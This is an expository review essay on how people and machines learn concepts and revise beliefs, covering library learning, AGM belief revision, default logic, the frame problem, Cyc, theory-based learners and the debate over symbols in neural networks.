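A learner who stored every expression she ever built would soon have a library too large to search. DreamCoder and similar programs keep the expressions that would have shortened their past solutions most. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, proposed that people instead keep what they expect to be useful in future. Both ideas use the same measure of how useful a set of stored expressions, or helpers, is:

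CU(H, P) = Σ |h| × occ(h, P)

H is the set of helpers and P is a collection of programs. For each helper h, |h| is its size in primitives, and occ(h, P) is the number of programs in P that contain it. A helper that occurs only inside a larger helper does not count again.

Suppose a helper's score is its size multiplied by the number of programs it occurs in. One helper has a size of 4 and occurs in three past programs but no future ones. Another has a size of 3 and occurs in two past programs and six future ones. On the past programs alone, the first scores 4 × 3 = 12 and the second 3 × 2 = 6, so a learner who considers only those keeps the first. Over all the programs, the first still scores 12, but the second scores 3 × 8 = 24. A real learner has to estimate the future uses. If she thinks there is a probability p that all six will occur, and otherwise none will, the second helper has an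 expected score of 6 + 18p, which is higher than 12 if p is more than a third.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues had people build geometric patterns on a 10 × 10 grid by applying operations such as adding, overlapping and reflecting to a few basic shapes. Participants could save anything they built as a helper and use it in later patterns. Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. In the first, each of 14 patterns extended an earlier one, so a learner could do well by considering only earlier patterns. In the second, 16 patterns came in groups of four, and the patterns in each group shared a hidden part. No pattern in a group was a quick modification of another, so saving the shared part was more useful than saving the finished patterns.

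People completed 92% of the patterns in the first experiment and 82% in the second. All but two of the 60 people saved at least one helper. As the patterns grew more complicated, people still took about three to five steps.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| No library | Ran out of computing time on pattern 7 in the first experiment and pattern 9 in the second |
| Saves only finished patterns | Completed the first experiment but failed from pattern 9 in the second |
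| Saves intermediate results at random | Failed on the last four patterns of the first experiment |
| Saves what best shortens past solutions | Completed both, but chose less useful helpers than people in the second |
| GPT-5.2, with or without a record of past patterns | Completed both, but chose less useful helpers than people in both |

The fourth model matched people well in the first experiment, where the same helpers were useful for past and future patterns. In the second, people's helpers were almost as useful across the whole set of patterns as the best that could be chosen with hindsight. Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people notice how the tasks are changing and save the helpers that will be useful next.

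That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study showed that several alternatives fail, but it did not include a model that predicts future patterns, so it did not show that prediction succeeds. The results for people are also based on the helpers that participants saved most often as a group. Thirty people who each made some poor choices could still produce a good list together, because few of them would make the same poor choice. And GPT-5.2, run at a low level of reasoning, is only one possible stand-in for the human sense of which shapes look natural. Perhaps people saved the hidden part because it looked like a good shape, without thinking about what would come next.

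### New thoughts or easier access to old ones?

A library of stored concepts doesn't let a learner with unlimited time and memory express anything new, because she can always replace a stored concept such as "stripes × length" with its parts. But it can let a learner with limited time or memory form concepts that she otherwise could not. The hidden rule, "stripes × length − spots", contains five symbols. Someone who can combine only three at a time cannot form it, however much evidence she sees. Once she has stored "stripes × length" as a single symbol, the rule needs only three, so she can form it even though her primitives have not changed.

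This answers Fodor if learning a concept means becoming able to use it, but it does not explain where the primitives come from. The library model had no "if", and it could not have acquired one by storing combinations of addition, subtraction and multiplication. If infants lack the logic to express exact numbers, then no library built from their rough estimates will contain "seven", and they need something like Carey's counting list. "Kangaroo" and Mary's concept of red also require contact with the things they refer to. "Prepaid restaurant" is much easier to explain, since the diner had all its parts before she walked into Legal Seafood.

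## How old beliefs are revised when experience contradicts them

The diner can now think "prepaid restaurant", but she still holds the belief that she brought to dinner on the first evening. With what she saw there, it makes three sentences:

1. All restaurants take payment after the meal.
2. Legal Seafood is a restaurant.
3. Legal Seafood took payment before the meal.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. She could drop the first and accept that restaurants differ. She could drop the second and decide that the place is a canteen, or drop the third and suppose that the cashier only wanted a deposit. Each choice restores consistency, and logic gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

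### The AGM theory

Belief revision means changing a set of beliefs to take in new information while keeping the set consistent. The dominant formal theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from them. Nobody draws all those conclusions, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as what a person is committed to believing.

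The theory has three operations:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the sentence p and all its consequences, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would conflict with it.

Revision combines the other two, with ¬p standing for "not p":

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Let p be "Legal Seafood takes payment before the meal". The diner's first two sentences imply ¬p, so she has to weaken her beliefs until they no longer imply ¬p, and can then add p. If we ignore her other beliefs, she loses least by keeping either only the rule about restaurants or only the fact that Legal Seafood is a restaurant. If she considers these options equally good, she keeps only what both options keep, so she gives up both sentences.

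A set of postulates limits what counts as a rational revision. The result must contain p (the Success postulate), it must be consistent unless p contradicts itself, and it may contain only what K and p together imply. If p is consistent with K, revision is the same as expansion. These requirements exclude many foolish revisions, but they don't determine whether the diner should give up the rule or the fact.

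To decide which beliefs to give up, Gärdenfors proposed ranking them by entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched the more useful it is for explanation and inquiry, and the least entrenched beliefs are given up first. On this view, a natural law should usually outrank a single fact. If the diner's rule counts as a law, she should keep it and conclude that Legal Seafood is not a restaurant, even though she is eating there. She gets a sensible answer only if her ranking already places the fact above the rule. Since the ranking presumably comes from experience, a theory of learning would have to explain it, but AGM takes it as given.

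The most disputed postulate is Recovery, which applies to contraction and requires that someone who gives up p and later accepts it again gets back everything she believed before. Suppose a woman reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery, she must believe again that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. This follows from the assumption that K includes every consequence of her beliefs, such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". A contraction that removes as little as possible leaves that belief in place.

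The success postulate, which requires revised beliefs to include the new information, is also open to doubt, because people sometimes refuse to believe what they are told. For example, a diner who is asked to pay before eating may decide that the cashier wants a deposit. The diner has then rejected the new sentence, that customers pay first, and kept the old ones.

### Rules that expect exceptions

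The conflict depends on the word "all". In 1980 the logician Raymond Reiter published default logic, which has rules such as this one:

```
IF    x is a restaurant, and nothing known rules out
      that x takes payment after the meal
THEN  x takes payment after the meal
```

In Reiter's logic, a diner can use the rule that the bill comes at the end of a meal unless she knows otherwise. When she arrives at Legal Seafood, she expects to pay at the end. When the cashier asks her to pay before she eats, she drops that expectation. This doesn't contradict the rule, and she can still use it at other restaurants. Standard logic is monotonic, which means that a new premise can never cancel a conclusion that already follows. Reiter's logic is called nonmonotonic because it allows this.

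Programmers often write the same idea as "if x is a restaurant and nothing about x is abnormal, then x takes payment after the meal". This version can fail when the program records an exception. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Sakama, 2023), which studies a programming language based on Reiter's logic, gives an example of a program with two lines. One line concludes p unless the program can establish q, and the other states that p is false. Because no line connects the falsity of p with q, the program has no acceptable set of conclusions. The diner's program would fail in the same way if it recorded the early payment but had no rule that early payment makes a restaurant abnormal.

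Defaults therefore handle the first evening well, but like frames, they don't change as exceptions accumulate. After fifty restaurants that take payment first, a diner relying on the default would still expect to pay at the end of the meal at the next one.

### How people withdraw a conclusion

In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne showed that people also withdraw conclusions that standard logic would let them keep. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (Dietz Saldanha and Kakas, 2020) describes her experiment. All three groups of participants read that a woman would study late in the library if she had an essay to finish. The second group also read that she would if she had a textbook to read, and the third group also read that she would if the library stayed open. Participants then received one more fact and chose what necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage who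 drew each conclusion.

| Fact → conclusion | Essay rule only | With textbook rule | With opening rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay → studies late | 96% | 96% | 38% |
| Does not study late → no essay | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| No essay → does not study late | 46% | 4% | 63% |
| Studies late → essay | 71% | 13% | 54% |

The first two conclusions are valid in standard logic, but mentioning opening hours made most people stop drawing them. The last two are fallacies, because she may study late for other reasons. People largely stopped committing them after reading about one such reason.

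Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen explain this pattern with default rules. Trehan, Laloi and colleagues (2005) set out the steps in *The Suppression Task Revisited*. People understand the first sentence as "if she has an essay and nothing is abnormal, she will study late". The sentence about opening hours suggests an abnormality, a closed library, so the two sentences combine into "if she has an essay *and* the library is open, she will study late". The essay alone is then not enough. The textbook sentence suggests another reason to study late, so the two combine into "if she has an essay *or* a textbook, she will study late". The essay is still enough, but its absence no longer implies that she won't study late. This accounts for all four large drops in the table, though not for the 38% who still drew the first conclusion.

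Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, keep the standard definition of validity and attribute the change to the context of the conversation. For them, "if it was raining, Alicia got wet" is true if she got wet in every rainy situation the speakers are considering. When someone mentions an umbrella, the speakers start to consider less typical situations and no longer accept the original sentence. Cariani and Rips also show that the effect occurs when participants have to judge whether a conclusion follows logically, so loose instructions alone don't explain it. Both accounts imply that people understand an ordinary "if" as holding under normal conditions, so the diner may never have believed a rule that covered all restaurants.

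### Which belief people give up

Byrne's participants never learned that a prediction had failed. Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, gave people a rule, a fact and the conclusion that followed, and then told them that the conclusion was false. In the first experiment, 120 students chose among three ways of restoring consistency. Half of them saw problems about letters and nonsense words, and the other half saw problems about ruins and aliens on another planet. These are the results for problems with the same form as the diner's:

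| What students gave up | Letters and nonsense words | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | 25% | 14% |
| The rule, and they became unsure of the fact | 38% | 29% |
| The rule only | 37% | 58% |

Two of the three options involved giving up the rule, so students choosing at random would have given it up two-thirds of the time. The third experiment removed this bias by offering one option that kept the rule and one that gave it up, in stories about everyday matters such as a photography club's membership rules. The 35 students gave up the rule in 82% of their choices.

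This reverses the ordering in which laws outrank facts. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people treat the facts as observations and the rule as a summary of them, so they reject the rule when it doesn't fit the facts. But the students had no prior experience with these rules, whereas the diner has eaten in many restaurants. The students also weren't given the option of adding an exception to the rule, which Elio and Pelletier consider a better response than simply believing it less. Some who chose to "disbelieve" the rule may have meant only that it has exceptions.

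People also gave up more than they had to. In some problems, the contradicted conclusion had supported a second conclusion that nothing contradicted. In 81% of choices, students became unsure of the second conclusion too, as if they were keeping track of which beliefs depended on which. In other problems, the new information left several possibilities open, and students often marked two sentences as uncertain when they could have kept the information that exactly one was true. Elio and Pelletier tested four formal definitions of the smallest possible change, and people followed none of them.

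How people explain a contradiction may determine which belief they revise. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues asked 62 people to explain conflicts between a rule and a fact. For example, the rule might be that worried people have trouble concentrating, and the fact that a particular worried person does not. Of the explanations that could be classified, 83% changed the rule, for instance by proposing that some people cope well with worry, and 17% rejected the fact. Vasileiou and colleagues call a change to the rule "non-minimal" because a rule carries more information than a fact, but in classical theories of revision either choice can be minimal.

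Their third study, with 60 people, is a better test because it replaced each general rule with several specific instances and counted the changes people made. Where one change would have been enough, people averaged 2.14 in the simplest problems and 2.87 in more complicated ones. But participants had also received an explanation from a source described as trustworthy. If they accepted that people with good coping strategies can concentrate, they had a reason to doubt every instance of the rule, so the extra changes may be sensible.

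Some evidence also supports the formal theories. Baker (2022), in *Do Humans Find Postulates of Belief Change Plausible?*, found in surveys that people's reasoning tended to fit the postulates when they judged each postulate's premises and conclusion separately. This is largely compatible with the other results, since a person can accept the new information and end up with consistent beliefs, as the postulates require, while giving up the rule that Gärdenfors would have kept.

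### The frame problem

So far the diner has had to choose among two or three sentences, but she believes many thousands of things, and the early payment affects almost none of them. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a version of this problem in 1969, when they used logic to describe the effects of actions. Suppose a program has the sentences "the menu is on the table" and "paying reduces the customer's bank balance". After the diner pays, the program can deduce that her balance is lower, but not that the menu is still on the table. For that it needs another sentence, such as "paying does not move menus", which is called a frame axiom.

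According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004), a model with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N axioms to state what each action leaves unchanged, because most actions don't affect most properties. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is close to 100,000 axioms.

The obvious remedy is to assume that things stay the same unless there is evidence of a change. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) states this assumption as "Generally, things remain as they were". Standard logic cannot express this as a default because it is monotonic, meaning that new facts never overturn an earlier conclusion. Circumscription is a nonmonotonic method that assumes as few changes as the known facts allow.

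Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott soon found a case in which this goes wrong. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The intended conclusion is that the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. But a story in which the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait, and the victim survives, contains no more unexplained changes, so minimising change does not exclude it. Reiter offered a solution in 1991 that needs roughly one statement for each property:

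p is true after an action ↔ the action makes p true, or p was true before and the action does not make it false

The gun stays loaded because waiting is not one of the actions that unload a gun. This works well when a modeller can list every action that affects each property, which is realistic for a puzzle or a factory robot but not for an everyday situation such as an evening out.

Fodor thought the main difficulty was that revising one belief can depend on all the others. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that anything a person knows may turn out to bear on any new belief. The diner might remember that a marathon is passing through town tonight, which could explain why the restaurant wants its money early, but a memory organized by topic would not store marathons under payment. He also argued that how well a belief is supported depends on the whole system of beliefs, for example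 on which revision leaves the simplest system. Symbolic operations respond to the form of the symbols they are applied to, and a sentence's form does not show how much accepting it would complicate the person's other beliefs. Fodor, the leading defender of the language of thought, therefore doubted that computation over its sentences could explain how people decide what to believe.

Fodor also objected to the assumption of inertia, which is that things remain as they were. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge then turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so an enormous number of things change at once. The assumption is therefore useful only to someone who already describes the world with the right properties.

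One reply is that people do not consider everything they know either. Most people who had just read about the general and the fortress did not see that the story could help with the tumour. ACT-R's activation estimates relevance from past use and present cues, with little computation, and it fails in somewhat similar ways to people. This makes the problem smaller, since a model only needs to do as well as a person. But people do sometimes think of the marathon, and nobody has shown that activation would retrieve it as often as they do.

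### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in Texas in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge. His staff entered it by hand in a logical language, in sentences such as "people who are asleep cannot see". In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, the project had taken well over a thousand person-years, and its knowledge base contained tens of millions of assertions.

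Cyc is too large to be a single consistent set of sentences, so it divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories. Assertions within one microtheory are supposed to be consistent, but different microtheories may contradict each other. For example, "customers pay after eating" could belong to a microtheory about table service and "customers pay first" to one about fast food. A microtheory can inherit assertions from more general ones, and most assertions are defaults that more specific exceptions can override. The division also shortens searches, because the program can ignore microtheories that do not apply.

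Using microtheories is a practical way to handle contradictions, but someone has to choose the right one. When the diner sits down at Legal Seafood, she does not know that she needs the microtheory for prepaid restaurants. If none exists, an editor has to notice the problem, decide what kind of exception it is and write the new assertions, which means the editor does the learning rather than the system.

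Lenat expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn mostly by reading, but Cyc never took over most of the work of adding knowledge. Middlesex University's lecture slides *Problems of Symbolic AI* conclude that a system has to learn knowledge and cannot simply be filled with it. Cyc is only one project, and slow inference or a lack of grounding might also explain its limited success. Its record is still strong evidence that a large store of facts does not by itself produce an ability to learn.

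### Learners that test and rewrite a theory

Other programs start out knowing very little about their surroundings and revise an explicit theory as they act. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes one called EMPA, which learns to play simple video games. Its theory of a game has three parts: what kinds of object there are and how they move, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. A game with only ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories.

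EMPA works in a cycle:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to find the theory that best explains what has happened so far.
2. It looks for pairs of objects that it has never seen touch, and makes bringing them together a goal.
3. It simulates possible actions with its current theory and picks a promising plan.
4. It acts, observes the result and updates the theory.

If EMPA steers its character into a red block and the character dies, theories with no rule that red blocks kill the character become improbable, and the planner avoids red blocks from then on.

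Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could guess from its appearance that something was a key or a monster. They measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 0.005, about 1,600 times the score of a player who completes two of the five in 250,000 steps. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a neural network that learns from rewards without an explicit theory, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times, while DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

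As Tsividis and colleagues point out, DDQN was never meant as a model of human learning, and it is now old, so the gap mainly shows how much prior knowledge helps. The versions of EMPA with parts removed are more informative. The version that explored at random, instead of seeking out untested combinations, failed badly at games that required a long sequence of steps before any reward.

EMPA had two large advantages over a person. It received a symbolic description of the screen, with objects and contacts already identified, and it built its theories in a version of the language in which the games were written, so it could nearly always express a correct theory. It also assumes that the same kind of contact always has the same effect. This lets it learn from one collision, but like the diner's "all", the assumption allows no exceptions, and a block that was deadly only sometimes would violate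 it. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that EMPA could be extended to infer probabilistic rules and subtypes of object.

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, built a model that tolerates exceptions and is not limited to one specialised language. It keeps a small pool of hypotheses, each consisting of a short English description and a Python program that makes the predictions. When a new example arrives, GPT-4, a large language model, uses the examples and the current pool to suggest revisions. The model then gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions and programs that better fit all the examples, drops those with low weight and duplicates those with high weight.

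The weights provide what defaults and frames lacked, a point at which exceptions should change the rule. In the version for number concepts, each extra word divides a hypothesis's prior by e, or about 2.7, and the initial setting allows a 1% chance that any example is wrong. Suppose the diner compares two hypotheses:

- "Restaurants take payment after the meal" (6 words)
- "Restaurants take payment after the meal unless the till is by the door" (13 words)

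The seven extra words make the rule with the exception about 1,100 times less probable than the simple rule at the start. Meals at ordinary restaurants without a till by the door fit both rules equally well. Each pre-paid meal at a place with a till by the door is 99 times more probable under the rule with the exception (0.99 against 0.01). After one such meal, the simple rule is still about 11 times more probable, and the evening counts as a probable error. After two, the rule with the exception is about 9 times more probable. The numbers are not realistic, because a real diner would hardly doubt that she had paid, but the calculation shows how a model can keep a rule after one contrary meal and revise it after a second.

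Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared the model with people on 250 list functions, including those Rule and colleagues had used. It predicted which functions people would find hard better than MPL did, using five suggestions at a time where MPL used 500,000 search steps. In a number game, people who saw 30, 31 and 33 early on tended to infer "numbers around 30" and to keep that idea even when later examples suggested multiples of three. When 31 appeared near the end, people settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. The model reproduced this difference, which is related to the garden-path effect, because the hypotheses in its pool influence which revisions the language model suggests. People who had to remember three other numbers while playing held to their first idea more strongly, and the model showed the same effect when its pool was reduced from 70 hypotheses to 20.

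The model can also choose its own experiments. In a game called Zendo, players build arrangements of coloured shapes to find out which ones satisfy a hidden rule. The model picks the arrangement whose result is expected to change its beliefs most. The diner could do something similar by visiting a place that has both a till by the door and waiters. After seven experiments, the model's judgments of new arrangements matched people's more closely than those of a Bayesian model designed for the game did. The match was best with a moderate amount of computation and worsened with more, which suggests that people consider only a few hypotheses.

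These results strongly support the view that people revise a few explicit hypotheses instead of searching blindly or repairing one perfect theory. They do not explain where the hypotheses come from, because GPT-4, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of human writing, generates every new hypothesis in the model. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot learn what GPT-4 does not already understand, and they doubt that the model describes fast learning that people cannot put into words.

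## Whether neural networks explain the same learning without explicit symbols

If a neural network such as GPT-4 can generate conclusions the diner might draw from her evening, perhaps a network could also learn from the evening without a symbolic model. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether that would make explicit symbols unnecessary in a theory of learning.

### Knowledge as connection weights

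A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network learns by changing its weights. In the simplest case, each weight changes by

Δw = η × (actual − expected) × input

where η sets the speed of learning.

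Suppose a tiny network predicts whether a customer pays before the meal (1) or after it (0). One input unit is on in every restaurant, and another is on only if there is a till by the door. Both weights start at 0, so the network predicts 0 everywhere. If the learning rate η is 0.2, one pay-first meal at a restaurant with a till raises both weights to 0.2. The prediction is now 0.4 for restaurants with a till, but it has also risen to 0.2 for all others. A pay-after meal at a restaurant without a till then lowers the first weight to 0.16. If the two kinds of meal keep alternating, the first weight approaches 0 and the second approaches 1.

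The network then behaves as if it followed the rule "places with a till by the door take payment first", but it contains no such sentence. Its input units still stand for things a person can name. Larger networks have layers of units between input and output that represent each thing as a pattern across many units, and each unit belongs to many patterns. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, so that training can adjust all the weights.

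### The past tense of English verbs

Children learning English often say "spoke" at first, then "speaked", and later "spoke" again. The traditional explanation is that they memorise a few verbs, discover the rule "add -ed", apply it too widely and then learn the exceptions. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland offered an explanation without a rule. Their network took the sound of a verb and produced the sound of its past tense. They trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network learned the first ten, then started adding "-ed" to some of the irregular verbs, and gradually corrected these errors.

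In a long critique published in 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that the network's errors appeared just when its vocabulary jumped from ten verbs to 420, about 80% of them regular, and that children's vocabularies show no such jump. The network also failed on about a third of the regular verbs that were not in its training data, and gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because its only input was sound, it could not distinguish "ring" from "wring", although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". Pinker and his colleagues proposed that people have a rule for regular verbs and a separate associative memory for irregular ones.

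Defenders of networks replied that these were faults of one early network. Later networks had more layers, vocabularies that grew gradually, and inputs for meaning as well as sound. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported a network that gave the right past tense for nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen. That answers the objection about "membled". In 2019, however, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater found that an older model based on rules matched people's answers for invented verbs better than the network did.

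McClelland and Patterson explain in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that the two accounts make opposite predictions. If there is a separate rule, children should acquire it suddenly, it should apply equally to every kind of verb, and brain damage should be able to impair it alone. In 1997 Michael Ullman and colleagues found evidence for the last prediction. Patients with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble with irregular verbs, and patients with Parkinson's disease had more trouble with regular ones. But two years later Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg produced a similar contrast in a single network. Damage to its units for meaning mainly affected irregular verbs, and damage to its units for sound mainly affected invented ones.

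Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the dispute, but they concluded that researchers in many areas of language had adopted the network's core ideas. The dispute showed that overusing a pattern is weak evidence for an explicit rule. If the diner gets out her purse too early at an ordinary restaurant, she may have formed the wrong rule, or one evening may have shifted her expectations about restaurants in general, as happened in the tiny network.

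### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a broader objection in 1988. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". In a symbolic model, both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different positions, so a model that can build one can build the other. A network could be wired to handle only the first sentence. Training might teach it both, but the connection between the two abilities would then depend on the training. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that in people the connection follows from how the mind is built. If a network did guarantee the connection, by combining stable parts according to their structure, they would regard it as an implementation of a symbolic model, much as a computer chip implements a program.

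One reply is that symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write rules that build "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs", so a symbolic theory also needs an assumption about which rules people have. Another reply is that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. According to the essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, adults who learn something new may generalise it systematically only 70 to 90% of the time. In one of its examples, people who had worked through problems about a simple kind of mathematical group did little better than chance on formal questions about such groups in general.

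These replies weaken the claim that human thought is perfectly systematic, but they do not explain why it comes as close as it does. For many years, neural networks did much worse than people, often failing on new combinations of familiar parts even when researchers trained them on perfectly systematic examples.

### Abilities that no longer prove the case for symbols

Researchers had inferred that the mind is symbolic because people can combine ideas freely, produce an unlimited number of new sentences and learn from a few examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that these abilities are no longer good evidence that people think by manipulating symbols, because neural networks now do similar things when judged by the same standards as people. Griffiths and colleagues still expect symbolic systems to be useful for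 describing which problems people solve, at Marr's computational level, but they think networks give an increasingly complete account of the steps people take to solve them.

Some of their evidence comes from ordinary use of language models, which can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Measurements also show that about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Networks often fail on very long or deeply nested sentences, but people do too, and linguists usually attribute people's failures to limited memory. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that limited memory may also explain some of the networks' failures.

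Their evidence about learning relies on meta-learning, which means training a network on many small learning tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Each task has a few examples to learn from and a few new cases to answer. Because the right answers differ from task to task, memorising them doesn't help, so training favours weights that make good use of the examples given.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known demonstration in 2023. They gave 25 people 14 examples of instructions in an invented language and asked them to carry out new ones by arranging coloured circles. For instance, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", "dax fep" means three red circles. People gave exactly the systematic answer 81% of the time. A fairly small network scored 82% after training on many such tasks, with the words' meanings changed each time.

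People and the network also made similar mistakes, such as treating each word as the name of one circle. But Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the network's practice tasks, so the resemblance shows that a network can have human-like biases, not that it would develop them without help. The network also failed completely on some tests that required more complicated sentence structures than it had practised. The experiment refuted the claim that a standard network cannot generalise systematically, but it did not show that people acquire this ability through similar practice.

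Griffiths and colleagues concede that companies train language models on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times the estimated 10 million to 100 million that a person needs. Networks trained on a human-sized amount of text have much weaker language skills. They also concede that small changes in capitalisation or spelling can change a model's response in unexpected ways. They add that most of the successful networks learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as computer code, mathematics and formal languages. Children also encounter such systems, especially at school, but far less than language models do.

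Supporters of symbolic models can therefore reasonably reply that if people produce text by manipulating symbols, a network that imitates the text should show signs of symbols however it works internally. So the networks' success removes an argument for symbols in the mind, but it gives no reason to think the mind lacks them.

### Relations with more than one role

Other critics doubt that networks represent relations properly. In their 2017 paper, Forbus and colleagues argued that lists of numbers cannot hold everything a person knows. The part of Cyc they used had over 118,000 attributes, 23,550 relations between two things and 4,786 relations among three. They calculated that describing situations directly this way would take hundreds of millions or even billions of numbers, and no compression method had come close to handling so many relations. They also argued that networks that read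 nested structures step by step would be too slow, since people can interpret a one-sentence metaphor within 1.5 seconds. Adding a new term, they said, usually meant retraining the network from scratch.

Language models have made most of this argument outdated. They can produce text about a very wide range of relations, and their underlying design, called a transformer, processes a whole passage in parallel (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Users can also introduce new terms during a conversation. The criticism that neural networks need too much data holds up better. Forbus and colleagues cite an experiment in which seven-month-old infants learned a simple syllable pattern from 16 examples, each heard three times. A model based on analogy needed no more examples than the infants, while the networks of the time needed many times more.

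Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, tried to identify what a network needs in order to reason about relations. They started from LISA, Hummel and Holyoak's model, which marks who plays which role by activating units at the same time. To represent a lion that is larger than a monkey, the units for "larger" fire in step with those for "lion", and the units for "smaller" fire in step with those for "monkey". Reversing the pairing represents a monkey that is larger than a lion, using the same units.

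Hummel and Heaton think many animals can make such pairings one at a time. A cat can judge that a surface is safe to walk on without representing a relation between two things, because the walker is always the cat. An animal must hold two pairings together to judge whether one object will fit inside another, since either object could be anything. Analogies also require the ability to remember which parts of one situation correspond to which parts of another. Hummel and Heaton removed one or both of these abilities from LISA and gave each version four kinds of task.

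| Task | Neither ability | Relations only | Mapping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer that a new table is safe to walk on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infer that a small toy can go on top of a large box | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choose a stick for catching termites by its shape, despite a misleading colour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Work out where to pour water into an unfamiliar coffee maker | No | No | No | Yes |

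In a seventeenth simulation, a version that had relations in memory but could not perceive them failed to place the toy. From these results, Hummel and Heaton conclude that basic symbolic thought needs both the ability to perceive relations and the ability to hold them in memory.

That holds for LISA, but the simulations provide less evidence about other networks. The researchers chose every object's features by hand and arranged them so that superficial similarity pointed to the wrong answer. The task was designed to require relations, so a version without them could hardly have succeeded. All the versions were also forms of LISA, so a transformer might still solve the same tasks in another way. Hummel and Heaton acknowledge that language models do well on some analogies and that nobody fully understands how.

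Hummel and Heaton's evidence against transformers comes from generated images. They asked three systems from 2025 for an image of a tent on the wing of a plane that was parked on the wing of a seagull. The systems often merged the bird with the plane or put the objects in the wrong places. Hummel and Heaton infer that these systems do not represent a role separately from the things that usually fill it. They predict that training on this example would correct this error but leave the same kind of error elsewhere.

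Later work on image generators partly supports them. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) considers requests such as "two blue cubes to the left of a vase with no flowers", which combine a number, a position and a negation. If a system met each of these three requirements 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all three 51% of the time. Real systems do worse than this kind of calculation predicts, because meeting one requirement often spoils another. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (November 2026) still described spatial relations as a known weakness of text-to-image systems.

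However, *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that this is not a fixed limit of the design. Small image generators trained from scratch on simple shapes learned colours and shapes first and spatial relations last. The largest ones all drew colours and shapes accurately, but their accuracy on relations varied greatly with the component that converted the text into numbers. Errors in pictures are also uncertain evidence about reasoning, since a system might represent a relation correctly and still draw it badly.

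### How new learning overwrites old

If the tiny network trains on ten pay-first meals in a row, all at places with a till, both its weights rise to about 0.5. Its prediction for ordinary restaurants also rises from 0 to about 0.5, although nothing about them has changed. In larger networks, this problem can be so severe that psychologists call it catastrophic interference. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add 1 to other numbers and then trained it only on adding 2. Within a few rounds, it could no longer add 1. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but they typically keep about half of it.

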